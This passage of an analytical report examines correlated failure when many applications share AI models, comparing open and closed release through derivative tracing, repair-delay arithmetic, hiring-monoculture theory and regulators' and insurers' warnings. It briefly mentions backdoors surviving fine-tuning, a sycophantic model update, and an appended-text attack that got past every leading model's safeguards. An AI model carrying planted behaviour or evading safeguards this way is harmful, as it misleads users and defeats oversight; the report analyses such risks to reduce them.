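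A fix reaches a smaller share of each successive generation of derivatives. If half the owners at each step rebuild their model after its parent has been fixed, the fix reaches half of the first generation and one-eighth of the third. Owners in later generations could start again from the fixed base model, but only if they know their model descends from it.

### Finding the affected derivatives

Most model pages on Hugging Face do not list a parent model, and the site does not check the entries on those that do. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that these gaps hide a model's history. It adds that AI bills of materials, lists of the components behind an AI product, will stay theoretical until someone can recover the missing data.

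Testing a model's weights can help identify the base model it came from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of 37 known base models. It gave no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, and it reads a typical 7-billion-weight model in about two minutes. At that speed, checking all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would take one computer 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days.

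The tool can also estimate how much each model contributed to a merge. For one merge of three models, the maker's published recipe gave shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. It cannot trace a distilled model to its teacher, and it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had enlarged an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold for reporting a match because they feared accusing someone of copying. A safety warning calls for a lower threshold, because an owner can quickly check an unnecessary warning, but a derivative that is missed keeps its flaw.

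Other tests compare models' outputs. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran one such test, designed by other researchers, on 160 pairs of a base model and its derivative and 2,400 unrelated pairs. It found 146 of the 160 related pairs (91.25%) and raised one false alarm. If a flaw affected 10,000 derivatives and 4,000 of them named their base, the test would find about 5,500 of the other 6,000 at the same success rate, leaving roughly 500 whose owners would receive no warning. But it can check only models that investigators can access, and many firms keep their fine-tunes private.

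Investigators also need to know which of two related models came first, since a flaw in both could have started in either. Li and colleagues work this out using a third model from the same family. Fine-tunes of one base usually change its weights in unrelated directions, so the weight changes from the base to two fine-tunes have a cosine similarity near zero. The changes from one fine-tune to the base and to the other fine-tune are more similar, because both include undoing the first fine-tune's training. If the two fine-tunes moved equally far from the base in unrelated directions, that similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Of the two models in question, the one with the lower similarity when changes are measured from it is probably the parent.

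This rule picked the right parent 95.3% of the time across 176 models in 16 families, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct answers came from uploaders' own records, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those records.

A model may also have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lists a model's likely ancestors and limits the chance of leaving one out. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names. None of the models had more than 3 billion weights.

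### What a delay costs

A simple measure of the damage is the number of affected applications multiplied by the days until repair. If 10,000 applications are down for 2 days, the loss is 20,000 application-days, the same as if 200 applications have a flaw for 100 days.

The measure counts every application-day equally, so it can understate the harm from either failure. If spare staff can cover for 1,000 applications, the two-day failure leaves 9,000 uncovered each day and the 100-day flaw leaves none. But if the flaw is a backdoor, an attacker has 100 days to use it on the 200 applications, and their owners may not know they need cover.

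Let A be the number of affected applications, d the days until somebody discovers the flaw and r the days needed to make a fix. For a closed model the loss is

A(d + r).

For an open model, suppose that a share q of owners install the fix after an average of T days, and that the others keep using the flawed version for L days. The loss is then

A[d + r + qT + (1 − q)L].

Hugging Face counts uploads and downloads but not how often users replace flawed models, so the values in the next table are invented. They are for a case in which a fix takes 4 days to make, owners who install it do so after 30 days on average, and the rest keep using the flawed model for a year.

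| Model | Loss per application after discovery | How much sooner discovery must come to match the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4 days | – |
| Open, 90% of owners install the fix | 68 days | 64 days |
| Open, 50% install it | 202 days | 198 days |
| Open, 10% install it | 336 days | 332 days |

Owners who never update cause most of the loss, even when they are only a tenth of all owners. Unused copies cause no loss, so models that their makers have abandoned matter only while people still use them.

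Open models can make up for slow repair if outside inspection finds flaws much earlier. If half the owners update, outsiders would have to find the flaw more than six months sooner. That is plausible for a flaw that a closed developer has no reason to look for, but current scanners are reliable only on simple backdoors.

Fine-tuning may also remove a flaw from some applications. Suppose the flaw survives in 20% of 1,000 derivatives, roughly the rate in one of the milder backdoor experiments. If half the owners update, the 200 affected applications still lose about 40,000 application-days after discovery, ten times as many as 1,000 applications on a closed model.

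### When slow updating helps

Slow updating protects people when an update is faulty. Suppose 10,000 applications use a model, and its developer takes four days to notice and withdraw a faulty new version. If the model is closed and every customer gets the update at once, the faulty version runs for 40,000 application-days. If the model is open and 100 owners install the new version each day, the number of applications running it rises steadily to 400 over the four days. That adds up to 800 application-days, provided that those owners go back to the old version promptly.

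Slow updating does harm when the flaw is already in the version everyone uses. At 100 installations a day, a fix takes 100 days to reach all 10,000 applications, which adds about 500,000 application-days to the loss. In this example, slow updating prevents about 39,000 application-days of loss on each bad update, so it reduces the total loss only if there are more than about 13 bad updates for every flaw in an existing version.

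Developers and customers can get some of the same protection and still fix known flaws quickly. A closed developer can send a new version to a few customers first, but this helps only if somebody is watching for the kind of problem the new version causes. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update, for example, did not prevent its release. Organizations that run open models can delay ordinary upgrades and install security fixes at once, if the developer labels the two separately.

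### Is a uniform system easier to defend?

Security researchers had a similar debate about ordinary computers. In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop machines, and held a workshop on the risk. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, presents the findings, which he wrote with Ken Birman. They sorted attacks by the mistake that makes them possible:

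- Configuration attacks exploit errors in how someone set up a machine. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and use it everywhere.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because one attack works on every machine.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Variety can make these worse by giving the attacker more kinds of machine to try.

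If each type of machine has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, and breaking into one machine gives access to the whole network, a network with one type has a 10% chance of being compromised and a network with four types has a 34% chance. This applies to AI agents within one company that act on each other's messages, but not to unrelated firms, since breaking into one gives no access to the others.

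Birman and Schneider recommended going ahead with the uniform desktops but adding artificial diversity, such as the scrambling Microsoft had built into Windows Vista. With scrambling, an attack that would have taken over a machine usually just crashes the program. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends the same combination and calls the usual view of monocultures oversimplified. They believed that configuration errors caused most vulnerability at the time, but the workshop had no data to confirm it.

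Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) adds that expertise is limited, so one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert administrators. It also points out that two systems offer little variety compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America.

The argument about configuration favours closed models, because one expert team sets up the servers and filters for everybody and can correct a mistake in one place. Firms that run open models themselves each have to secure their own servers and choose their own filters, and some will do it badly. If those firms all use the same base model, they share its flaws but have no central team protecting them.

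Large open models are a partial exception because a few expert companies host them, and each can replace a flawed model for all its customers at once. Fixes to small models and private fine-tunes still depend on thousands of separate owners.

Artificial diversity is harder to apply in either regime. It protects a program by scrambling details that an attack relies on but ordinary users never notice. A jailbreak or prompt injection relies on how the model interprets language, and scrambling that would damage the model's normal work. The workshop report acknowledged a similar limit, that diversity could not at the time stop attacks that exploit the intended meaning of an interface. Compressing or lightly fine-tuning a model changes its weights, but a compressed copy can still make most of the original's mistakes. Birman and Schneider's case for uniformity depended on artificial diversity to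 handle flaws in the shared software, and shared models have no good equivalent yet.

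## Why do users converge on the same models?

Nobody can yet scramble a shared model to protect its users, so variety has to come from firms choosing different models. Firms are free to choose among many models, both paid and free to download, but most pick from the same few. A simple hiring problem shows how this can happen even when every firm chooses sensibly.

### When a better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

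Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a more accurate ranking produced by an algorithm. If both buy the ranking, they get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. In the Mallows model, each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the staff. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

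| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it and get 61.8 each, although they would have got 62.1 each by relying on their own staff. They do worse because a candidate whom the shared list wrongly ranks last has no chance at either firm. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, and 11.6% when their less accurate staff judge separately.

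The loss in this example is under 0.5% and depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the staff. If each misplaced pair multiplied the probability by 0.44 instead of 0.46, both firms would gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in another case with three candidates. With three firms and four candidates, they find an average of 0.551 per firm with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

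They prove that, however good the staff are, some algorithm more accurate than they are will produce this trap if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must still be better on average than the next one down. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of ranking errors may not. Under one standard alternative, sharing a ranking has no effect, so each firm should use the most accurate one.

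The trap requires firms that compete for the same people, but it can happen without an outage, attack or defective model. An airline's chatbot doesn't give worse answers when a pharmacy's chatbot uses the same model. But the reason for converging does carry over to language models: each firm compares the options for its own purposes and has no reason to count the effect of its choice on others.

### Larger markets

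Separate judgement can help employers much more when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which every firm wants the same applicants, but applicants prefer different firms. If firms judge separately, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly enough to be hired. With enough firms, a strong applicant almost always gets such a rating and a weak one almost never does. Together, the firms hire nearly all the best people, even if each firm's judgement is poor.

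This holds only if very large errors of judgement are rare. If they are common, separate judgement becomes no better than hiring at random, according to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026).

In Peng and Garg's model, applicants do better on average when firms share an algorithm. Anyone the algorithm rates highly enough gets offers from every firm and takes their first choice. The number of people without a job is the same either way because the number of jobs is fixed, but a shared algorithm is more likely to leave out someone whom firms with perfect information would have hired.

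Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss to employers in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When no firm wants to change its ranking method, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best the firms could have achieved, for any number of firms and ranking methods. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.)

The proof compares the actual hires with the best possible ones. For each firm, the person it would have hired under the best arrangement is either already taken when its turn comes or still available. If those already taken account for at least half of the best total, the actual hires, which include them, are worth at least half. Otherwise, at least half of the value was still available, and firms could have got it by changing methods. Since no firm wants to change, their current hires must be worth at least half too.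 The proof requires every method to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without that condition, there is no limit to the loss.

A loss of up to half is not very reassuring, although the loss is usually much smaller. The limit also applies only to the average result, so it is little reassurance to insurers and hospitals, for which the worst days matter most.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. They argue that separate judges rarely make independent errors, because people and algorithms share biases and information. A single algorithm could also combine many opinions. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates chose slightly better people than firms judging separately, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting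 all those opinions may be too expensive. The combined algorithm would still be a single system that could fail for everyone at once.

Hiring data suggest that job applicants face the same judgement repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monoculture*, by the blogger elmerdata, summarises a 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used tests from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. People would have had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the share rejected from every job below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

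The vendor's models varied enough that when the researchers scored 939 applicants with all 495 applicable models, no applicant failed every one. But 42 models screened people for more than one employer, and the same model could screen a person again when they applied for a similar job. The study covers one vendor's game-based tests, so the numbers may not apply to résumé screening or chatbots.

### Why a second model rarely pays

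Few organisations can build their own systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives this as one cause of monoculture, and reports that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service. Firms that buy a model tend to read the same test results, so if one model scores best, many will reasonably choose it.

Convergence can also prevent users from finding out that another model is better. Hedden and Raghavan simulate people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If a good option has a run of bad luck early on, people who share one record all abandon it and never learn their mistake. Groups with separate records are less likely to all make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan consider this the strongest objection to monoculture, though they note that a few people who experiment can be enough to prevent the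 problem. Firms choosing language models do experiment, and market leaders have changed quickly, so the problem is probably worse for obscure models than for well-known rivals.

For a small firm, a backup model may cost more than it saves. If a shop loses $1,000 each day its chatbot is down, and its model is down on 1% of days, it loses $3,650 a year. A backup that is down equally often, with a correlation of 0.1 between the two models' outages, would save about $3,250 of that. But someone has to connect the backup, rewrite the instructions for it, check its answers and repeat the checks when either model changes. A week of a programmer's time could cost more than the saving. A bank that loses $1 million each day its chatbot is down would save about $3.25 million, so the work would be worth paying for.

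The leading model is also easier to use because developers make guides, compressed copies and connecting software for the models they expect others to use. Qwen's large share of new derivative models gives them a reason to start with Qwen. A firm that chooses a less common model has to do more of this work itself.

Firms also don't bear the risk that their choice of model adds for others. In the rough model where a day's total loss is the square of the number of failed applications, suppose those applications share the loss equally. If 1,000 applications use one AI model that fails on 1% of days, each loses an average of 10 units a day. A firm that moves to an equally reliable AI model with independent failures reduces its own loss to about 0.11 units a day, because it usually fails alone. The other 999 firms together save about 9.9 units a day, because fewer applications now fail at once.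 The move saves about 19.8 units a day in total, but the firm that makes it gets only half of that. If moving cost the firm 15 units a day, it would stay, even though the group would be better off if it moved.

The firm in this example gains a lot by using a different model, since working while every competitor is down can be profitable. This may be why some firms do so. But if losses don't grow with the number of failures, as with the shop, moving to an equally reliable model benefits nobody. The incentive to switch is therefore strongest in the few industries where simultaneous failures are costly, provided firms know how many competitors use the same model.

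### Warnings from supervisors

Financial supervisors worry about shared models because traders who act alike can move prices. If many funds use models that react to bad news by selling the same bonds, their sales push the price down, which may lead the models to sell more. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), as quoted by elmerdata, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based traders could take "increasingly correlated positions" because many of them rely on the same data or on a few open-source or vendor-provided models.

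The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, gave a similar warning in its June 2026 annual report. According to elmerdata's paraphrase, it wanted supervisors to see enough of firms' AI use to detect correlated exposures, herding and possible collusion between algorithms.

Neither warning obliges a bank to use a different model. MLex's *AI faces closer scrutiny from Bank of England over risks* (2025) reports that the Financial Policy Committee cited a "high degree of uncertainty" about AI's effects and planned to extend its monitoring. Linklaters' *Bank of England considers financial stability implications of AI* adds that the Bank acknowledged that more regulation might be needed. The Bank has since started working with other countries to simulate how AI trading agents might worsen a crisis by herding, according to a letter from deputy governor Sarah Breeden described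 in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. Simulations could show how much variety among models would help, but PYMNTS gives no results.

Existing binding rules cover related problems. Since 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits check whether a tool treats groups differently, not how many employers use it, so a tool could pass its audits and still reject the same people at every employer that uses it. Enforcement has also been weak. State auditors found at least 17 compliance problems among 32 companies where the city had found only one, according to elmerdata. A rule on shared models would be harder to enforce because no single employer would be breaking it.

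### Insurers and the Zurich report

In November 2026 the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published a report on how AI losses spread. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), the report distinguishes concentration, when firms depend on the same supplier, from correlation, when systems with no common supplier fail alike because they have similar data, designs or ways of reaching decisions. Correlation may never cause one visible outage. Insurers might notice it only as a pattern of claims, complaints and lawsuits at firms that seem unrelated.

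The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside experts between July and September 2026. Interviews can show what insurers worry about, but they don't measure how often different systems fail together. Zurich commissioned the study, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, and an insurer may benefit when customers take a risk more seriously.

Customers who could switch to another developer were protected when Fable 5 disappeared in June 2026. The conclusion Moneycab reports, that using several suppliers gives firms a false sense of security, is therefore too broad. It applies better to wrong answers, since models from different developers often give the same ones.

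Swiss Re, a reinsurer, and the London School of Economics have also warned that similar models could make firms react faster and more uniformly in a crisis. They counted 24% more links than in 2019 between the risks that 91 large American companies report, according to Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken*. That figure covers many kinds of risk and comes from company disclosures, so it is weak evidence about shared AI models.

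Insurers can do more than warn, because they set prices and conditions. According to Willis' *Leaders must move from caution to control as AI reshapes risk* (2026), some insurers still rely on older policies that don't mention AI, while others sell explicit AI cover and check how customers manage their systems. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, written before any AI exclusion had formally taken effect, argues that insurers should encourage better risk management instead of excluding AI, because exclusions leave businesses exposed.

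An exclusion like Chubb's for widespread AI events might still encourage variety, because a customer with an unusual model is less likely to lose its cover. But customers would have to know how widely others use their model, and most don't. A discount for a tested backup would be a more direct incentive, though it would mainly reduce outage claims. Zurich acknowledges in *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* that some risks remain beyond commercial insurance, and the failure of a widely used model is probably one of them under Leung and colleagues' conditions.

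### Which remedies would spread the risk?

A tested second supplier is the most practical protection for firms that lose a lot in an outage, but it does less for the market if everyone has the same backup. If one of k equal suppliers fails and its customers spread evenly across the others, the load on each remaining supplier rises by a fraction 1/(k − 1), or 25% with five suppliers. If the customers all move to one supplier, its load doubles, whatever the value of k. Firms could reduce this risk by choosing a less popular backup and reserving capacity in advance.

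A self-hosted open model kept as a backup avoids the rush for capacity because other firms' outages don't add load to the firm's own computers. But the firm has to pay for computers it rarely uses, and the model may be less capable than the one it replaces. Renting computers only when needed may not work during a cloud outage like Amazon's, when firms couldn't start new servers. A hospital could keep a small model running for its most urgent tasks, but a shop would do better to have staff answer the phone. If many firms keep the same open model in reserve, any flaw in it affects them mainly on the few days they use it.

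Supervisors' registers could reveal dependence that no firm can see alone, though they would not make failures less correlated. Suppose 100 banks each buy a chatbot from a different vendor. Counting vendors gives 100 equal suppliers. If a register showed that 70 of the chatbots use one base model and the other 30 each use a different one, the concentration index would be about 0.49, equivalent to about two equal suppliers. A regulator could then decide where to require backups, and could warn the affected banks when someone finds a flaw in a model.

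A useful register would need to list each product's base model, version, host and backup. Many firms would first have to find out what they use. The insurer AXA XL, in a report with the security consultancy S-RM, calls an inventory of AI use a starting point for resilience, according to Professional Security's *AI round-up*. Vendors may not disclose their base models, and the entries would go out of date with each update. Attackers could also use a leaked register to find products that share a weakness.

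Developers could train models to make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several accurate models trained on one dataset can fail together as rarely as models trained on separate datasets, and the answer depends on why a model is wrong.

Sometimes the training data lack information the models need. Suppose 1% of qualified loan applicants belong to a small group, and a bank trains its models on a random sample of 100 qualified applicants. The probability that the sample contains nobody from the group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. All the models may then reject the group, and training more models on the same sample won't help. With 500 applicants, the probability falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can solve this type of problem.

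Other mistakes depend on random choices during training. If a different random start often leads to the right answer, running the training again can help. Cohen and colleagues show this for methods that are replicable, meaning that the same random choices usually give the same result on different samples. Let q < ½ be the probability that one model gets a particular case wrong, and let ρ here measure how often the replicable method gives different results (not the error correlation). With probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of sample, k models trained on it all get the case wrong with probability at most

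(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

For q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, five models would all be wrong at most 0.24% of the time on at least 90% of samples. But replicable methods need far more data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend training each model on a separate part of the data when there are only a few models. In a simplified setting, two models trained on separate halves are less likely to fail together than two copies of one model trained on all the data.

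These are mathematical results about yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave text generation and models built on shared pretrained components to future work. Splitting a web corpus among several models would be technically easy, but each model would train on less text and might be less accurate. The developer would have to persuade customers to accept a weaker model for the sake of other customers, who would each still have the incentive to choose a stronger model that led them to the same one in the first place.

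## Which release regime spreads the risk better?

Firms gain little by choosing a less common model, and developers gain little by training one, so policy on releasing weights might do more than market incentives to add variety. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models can reduce monoculture. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) makes a similar argument in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report. They reason that open release produces more varied models, prevents any one party from shutting down every copy, and lets outsiders look for flaws.

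### Does open release produce more varied models?

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the danger of a shared component with Meltdown and Spectre, two processor security flaws that put a huge number of machines at risk because so many depended on Intel or ARM-based chips. Foundation models could create a similar dependence, but open models are easier to customise than closed ones. Customised models may behave more differently from one another, which should make their failures less uniform. NTIA adds that open weights give firms that build products more models to choose from, including alternatives to the leading closed models.

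The argument is weakest in assuming that customised models will fail differently. Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues tested this assumption in *Generative AI Governance*, using records of 1.17 million job applications to eight US firms between 2014 and 2018. They focused on about 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of the firms. For each firm, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B on the firm's hiring data to predict which applicants it had called back. They also trained simpler statistical models for each firm. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, but only the Llama copies tended to wrongly reject the same people at different firms.

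Krishnan and colleagues call these findings preliminary and don't give the size of the correlation. They used only one base model, so the test can't show how much eight different bases would have helped. But the test resembles what supporters of open release have in mind, with each firm adapting a model to its own data, and the adaptation did not make the errors independent. The original Llama models had almost no ability to predict callbacks, and their errors were uncorrelated until fine-tuning made the models good enough to use.

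Cohen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many tasks allow a large number of equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. They point out that ordinary training often fails to produce such variety unless developers aim for it. A firm that fine-tunes a model usually aims for accuracy on its own data and has no reason to check whether its mistakes match a competitor's.

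NTIA concedes that a popular open model could also create a monoculture. Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives in February 2026 suggests this has already happened, at least among firms that build on open models.

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) gives a reason to expect such clustering. Publishing weights lets more people reuse a model but does not give them the computers, data and staff needed to train one from scratch. The important "editorial" decisions, such as what text to include, happen during that training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Llama 2 alone would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and leading models now cost far more. According to NTIA, Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds.

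Widder and colleagues also argue that large companies use openness to strengthen their position, because outside developers improve the company's technology for free and make it the standard. NTIA warns that open weights could make the market look more diverse than it is. Events since 2023 partly support Widder and colleagues' argument. Openness did not protect Meta, which lost its lead to Alibaba. But Alibaba is also a large technology company, and it dominates new derivative models even more than Meta did.

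### No single off switch

Kapoor and colleagues call open release irreversible, since users can keep their copies and share them. That permanence is the main attraction for firms worried about losing a model. NTIA notes that established companies may cut off API access to start-ups that threaten them, as OpenAI has since proposed to do to Cursor. The Commerce Department's order stopped every copy of Fable 5 in one evening, which nobody could do to a model with open weights.

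The developer of a closed model also decides alone what the model will refuse to do. Kapoor and colleagues object that this imposes one view of acceptable behaviour on everybody. It can cause correlated failure too, because a filter that wrongly blocks harmless medical questions blocks them in every health application that uses the model. Users of an open model can change the filter or the model itself.

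Nobody can recall a defective open model, however, because it has no off switch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that openness can undermine safety, even when the developer means well, if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open developers usually can't see how people use their models. They suggest that developers could work on monitoring with the companies that host open models, since those companies know which models they are running. This would not cover models that firms run on their own computers.

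With an open model, the power to cut off access may also pass from the developer to a cloud company. NTIA cites a comment by the American Civil Liberties Union and others that the major cloud companies are not obliged to host open models and may favour their own. A firm that runs a model itself avoids this problem, but few can do that with the largest models.

The best argument for open release is still that a developer cannot switch off a copy on a firm's own machine, which keeps working whatever happens to the developer. This is true regardless of how many base models people use or what survives fine-tuning.

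### Inspection by outsiders

Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers, auditors and journalists can examine open models more thoroughly than closed ones. They point out that outsiders, including the groups harmed most, found problems in earlier technologies that developers had missed. Closed developers also make some research harder by retiring models needed to repeat experiments and by using filters that can hide the behaviour under study.

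But Kapoor and colleagues concede that weights make scrutiny possible without ensuring that anyone does it. Some questions also require the training data. For example, to tell whether a model has amplified a bias, researchers must compare the model's bias with the bias in its data.

Widder and colleagues add that people learn less from inspecting a model than from inspecting ordinary software. A programmer can usually work out what well-documented open code will do, but an AI system's code and documentation do not show how it will perform in a particular setting. West, one of the three, later agreed in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its published parts, but she considers a fully open system a "step change better" than a closed one.

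That is a reasonable position on flaws that researchers know how to look for. It is less convincing on backdoors, since today's scanners reliably detect only simple ones. Finding a flaw also doesn't settle who has to fix it. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it is unclear how responsibility for safety is divided between an open model's developer and its users. Each may therefore assume that the other has done the checks.

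### The case for closed provision

The main argument for closed models is that one developer can notice attacks and repair the model for all its customers. Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers generally lack the user feedback and conversation records that closed developers use to improve their models. Users of open models also split their effort among many customised versions, which reduces economies of scale.

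A single system may also be easier to check, as Hedden and Raghavan argue in the case of hiring. If all firms use one algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets a job, so an auditor can trace an unfair result to its source. If each firm uses its own, the result depends on many rankings and on the order in which the firms hire.

They also show that the better choice depends on what a check can rule out. Imagine 100 candidates, 90 jobs and a group of 10 people. If no algorithm in use ranks all 10 at the bottom, a shared algorithm always gives at least one of them a job, while separate algorithms could still leave out the whole group by bad luck. But if every algorithm ranks some group entirely at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, and separate ones may not. The same reasoning applies to language models. If testers can confirm that a shared model lacks a particular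 fault, sharing it is safe in that respect, but they can rarely confirm that a model has no backdoor.

Krishnan and colleagues object to closed provision because a small number of mostly closed models are taking the lead in generative AI. They argue that the risk could be far greater than market shares suggest, because the models' training data overlap. As evidence of a shared weakness, they cite a 2023 study in which a simple kind of attack, adding a string of text to the end of a request, got past the safeguards of every leading model then trained to refuse harmful requests.

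Another objection is that popularity attracts attackers. Windows' huge market share gave criminals a reason to invest in finding its flaws, and a dominant AI model offers a similar reward. A central team may therefore defend its model better, but that model also faces more attacks. A dominant open model would attract attackers too, and its users have no central team to defend it.

West doubts that large companies will spend enough on security even when they can afford it. In her account, they protected the parts of the internet that made them money, such as payments, and did much less elsewhere. After the Heartbleed flaw compromised web traffic around the world, technology firms paid to maintain OpenSSL, the free software that contained it, but the funding did not last. The case counts against relying on large firms' generosity, but it also weakens the case for openness. OpenSSL's maintenance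 had relied on what West calls "the free time of two guys named Steve", even though much of the web depended on the software and anyone could read its code.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, object to any defence with a single point of control. They are discussing proposals to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They consider such controls brittle, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat them and leave society unprepared. They prefer to spread the defences, for example by helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix their own vulnerabilities. Their argument applies only partly to closed models. A closed model's filters are also a single point of control, and a jailbreak that defeats them exposes every customer. But a developer can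 repair its filters within weeks, which is much easier than recovering control of a technology after it has spread.

### The five kinds of failure compared

Neither regime spreads the risk better for every kind of shared failure. The table compares a closed model with an open-weight model used by the same number of applications.

| Failure | Regime | How many applications it reaches | How long it lasts | Who can act |
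|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or withdrawal | Closed | All the developer's customers, though cloud partners may stay up | Hours for most outages; 18 days for Fable 5 | The developer, or the government that gave the order |
| | Open | One host's customers, or everyone in a shared cloud region | Hours | The firm, by moving to another host |
| Wrong answers | Closed | Every application that uses the model | Until the developer improves the model | The developer |
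| | Open | Nearly all copies, and an unknown share of fine-tunes | Until each owner replaces the model | Each owner |
| Successful attack | Closed | Every application that uses the model | Days or weeks after discovery | The developer, which can see attacks on many customers |
| | Open | All copies, and many fine-tunes | Indefinitely on copies that nobody updates | Each host or owner |
| Planted behaviour | Closed | Every application that uses the model | Until the developer finds it | The developer |
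| | Open | All copies, and from 7% to over 90% of fine-tunes, judging by experiments | Until each owner replaces the model | Anyone can search the weights, but each owner must replace them |
| Harmful update | Closed | All customers who have not pinned an older version | About four days for the sycophantic GPT-4o | The developer |
| | Open | Only owners who install it | Until the owner goes back | Each owner |

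Open models have a clear advantage in outages, withdrawals and harmful updates, while closed models have a clear advantage against attacks that somebody has noticed. For wrong answers and planted behaviour, which regime is better depends on the inheritance rate h, how many owners update, and who looks for the flaw.

A firm can use the same comparison to choose between open and closed models. A bank that fears losing access to a hosted model has more reason to run its own copy. A small shop without security staff is probably better off with a closed model, since it would never update its own copy.

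### A scenario with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how market shares and inheritance together affect how often at least half of all applications fail in the same year. Each model has a 10% chance of a serious failure each year, independent of the others. In the closed market, three developers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of all applications. In the open market, three model families serve 70%, 20% and 10%, and a failure in a family reaches a share h of the applications built on it.

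In the closed market, this happens if the largest developer's model fails, or if it keeps working and both others fail. The chance is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109,

or about 11% a year.

In the open market, a failure in the largest family takes down 0.7h of all applications. If h is 0.9, that is 63%, while the other two families together could take down only 27%. The chance that at least half of all applications fail in a year is therefore exactly 10%, the chance that the largest family fails. If h is 0.4, the chance is zero, because even a failure of all three families would take down only 40%. The largest family alone is enough once h reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Just below that value, half of the applications fail only if the largest family and at least one other fail in the same year, which has a 1.9% chance.

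Suppose that half of all applications use the closed models and half use the open ones, in the same proportions as before. With h at 0.9, a failure in the largest closed model takes down 25% of applications and a failure in the largest open family takes down 31.5%, so no single failure takes down half. The chance of losing at least half in a year falls to about 1.4%, of which one percentage point comes from those two failing in the same year.

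| Market | At least half of applications fail | At least 30% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three closed developers | 10.9% | 19.0% |
| Three open families, h = 0.9 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Three open families, h = 0.4 | 0% | 1.9% |
| Even split, h = 0.9 | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Even split, h = 0.4 | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The ranking changes at the lower threshold in the last column. With h at 0.9, the mixed market is more likely than the open one to lose 30% of its applications. Its largest failure is half the size, but its other failures can more easily add up to 30%. Which market is better depends on what share of applications must fail before the harm is serious. A hospital system with enough spare staff to cover for 40% of its tools would prefer the mixed market.

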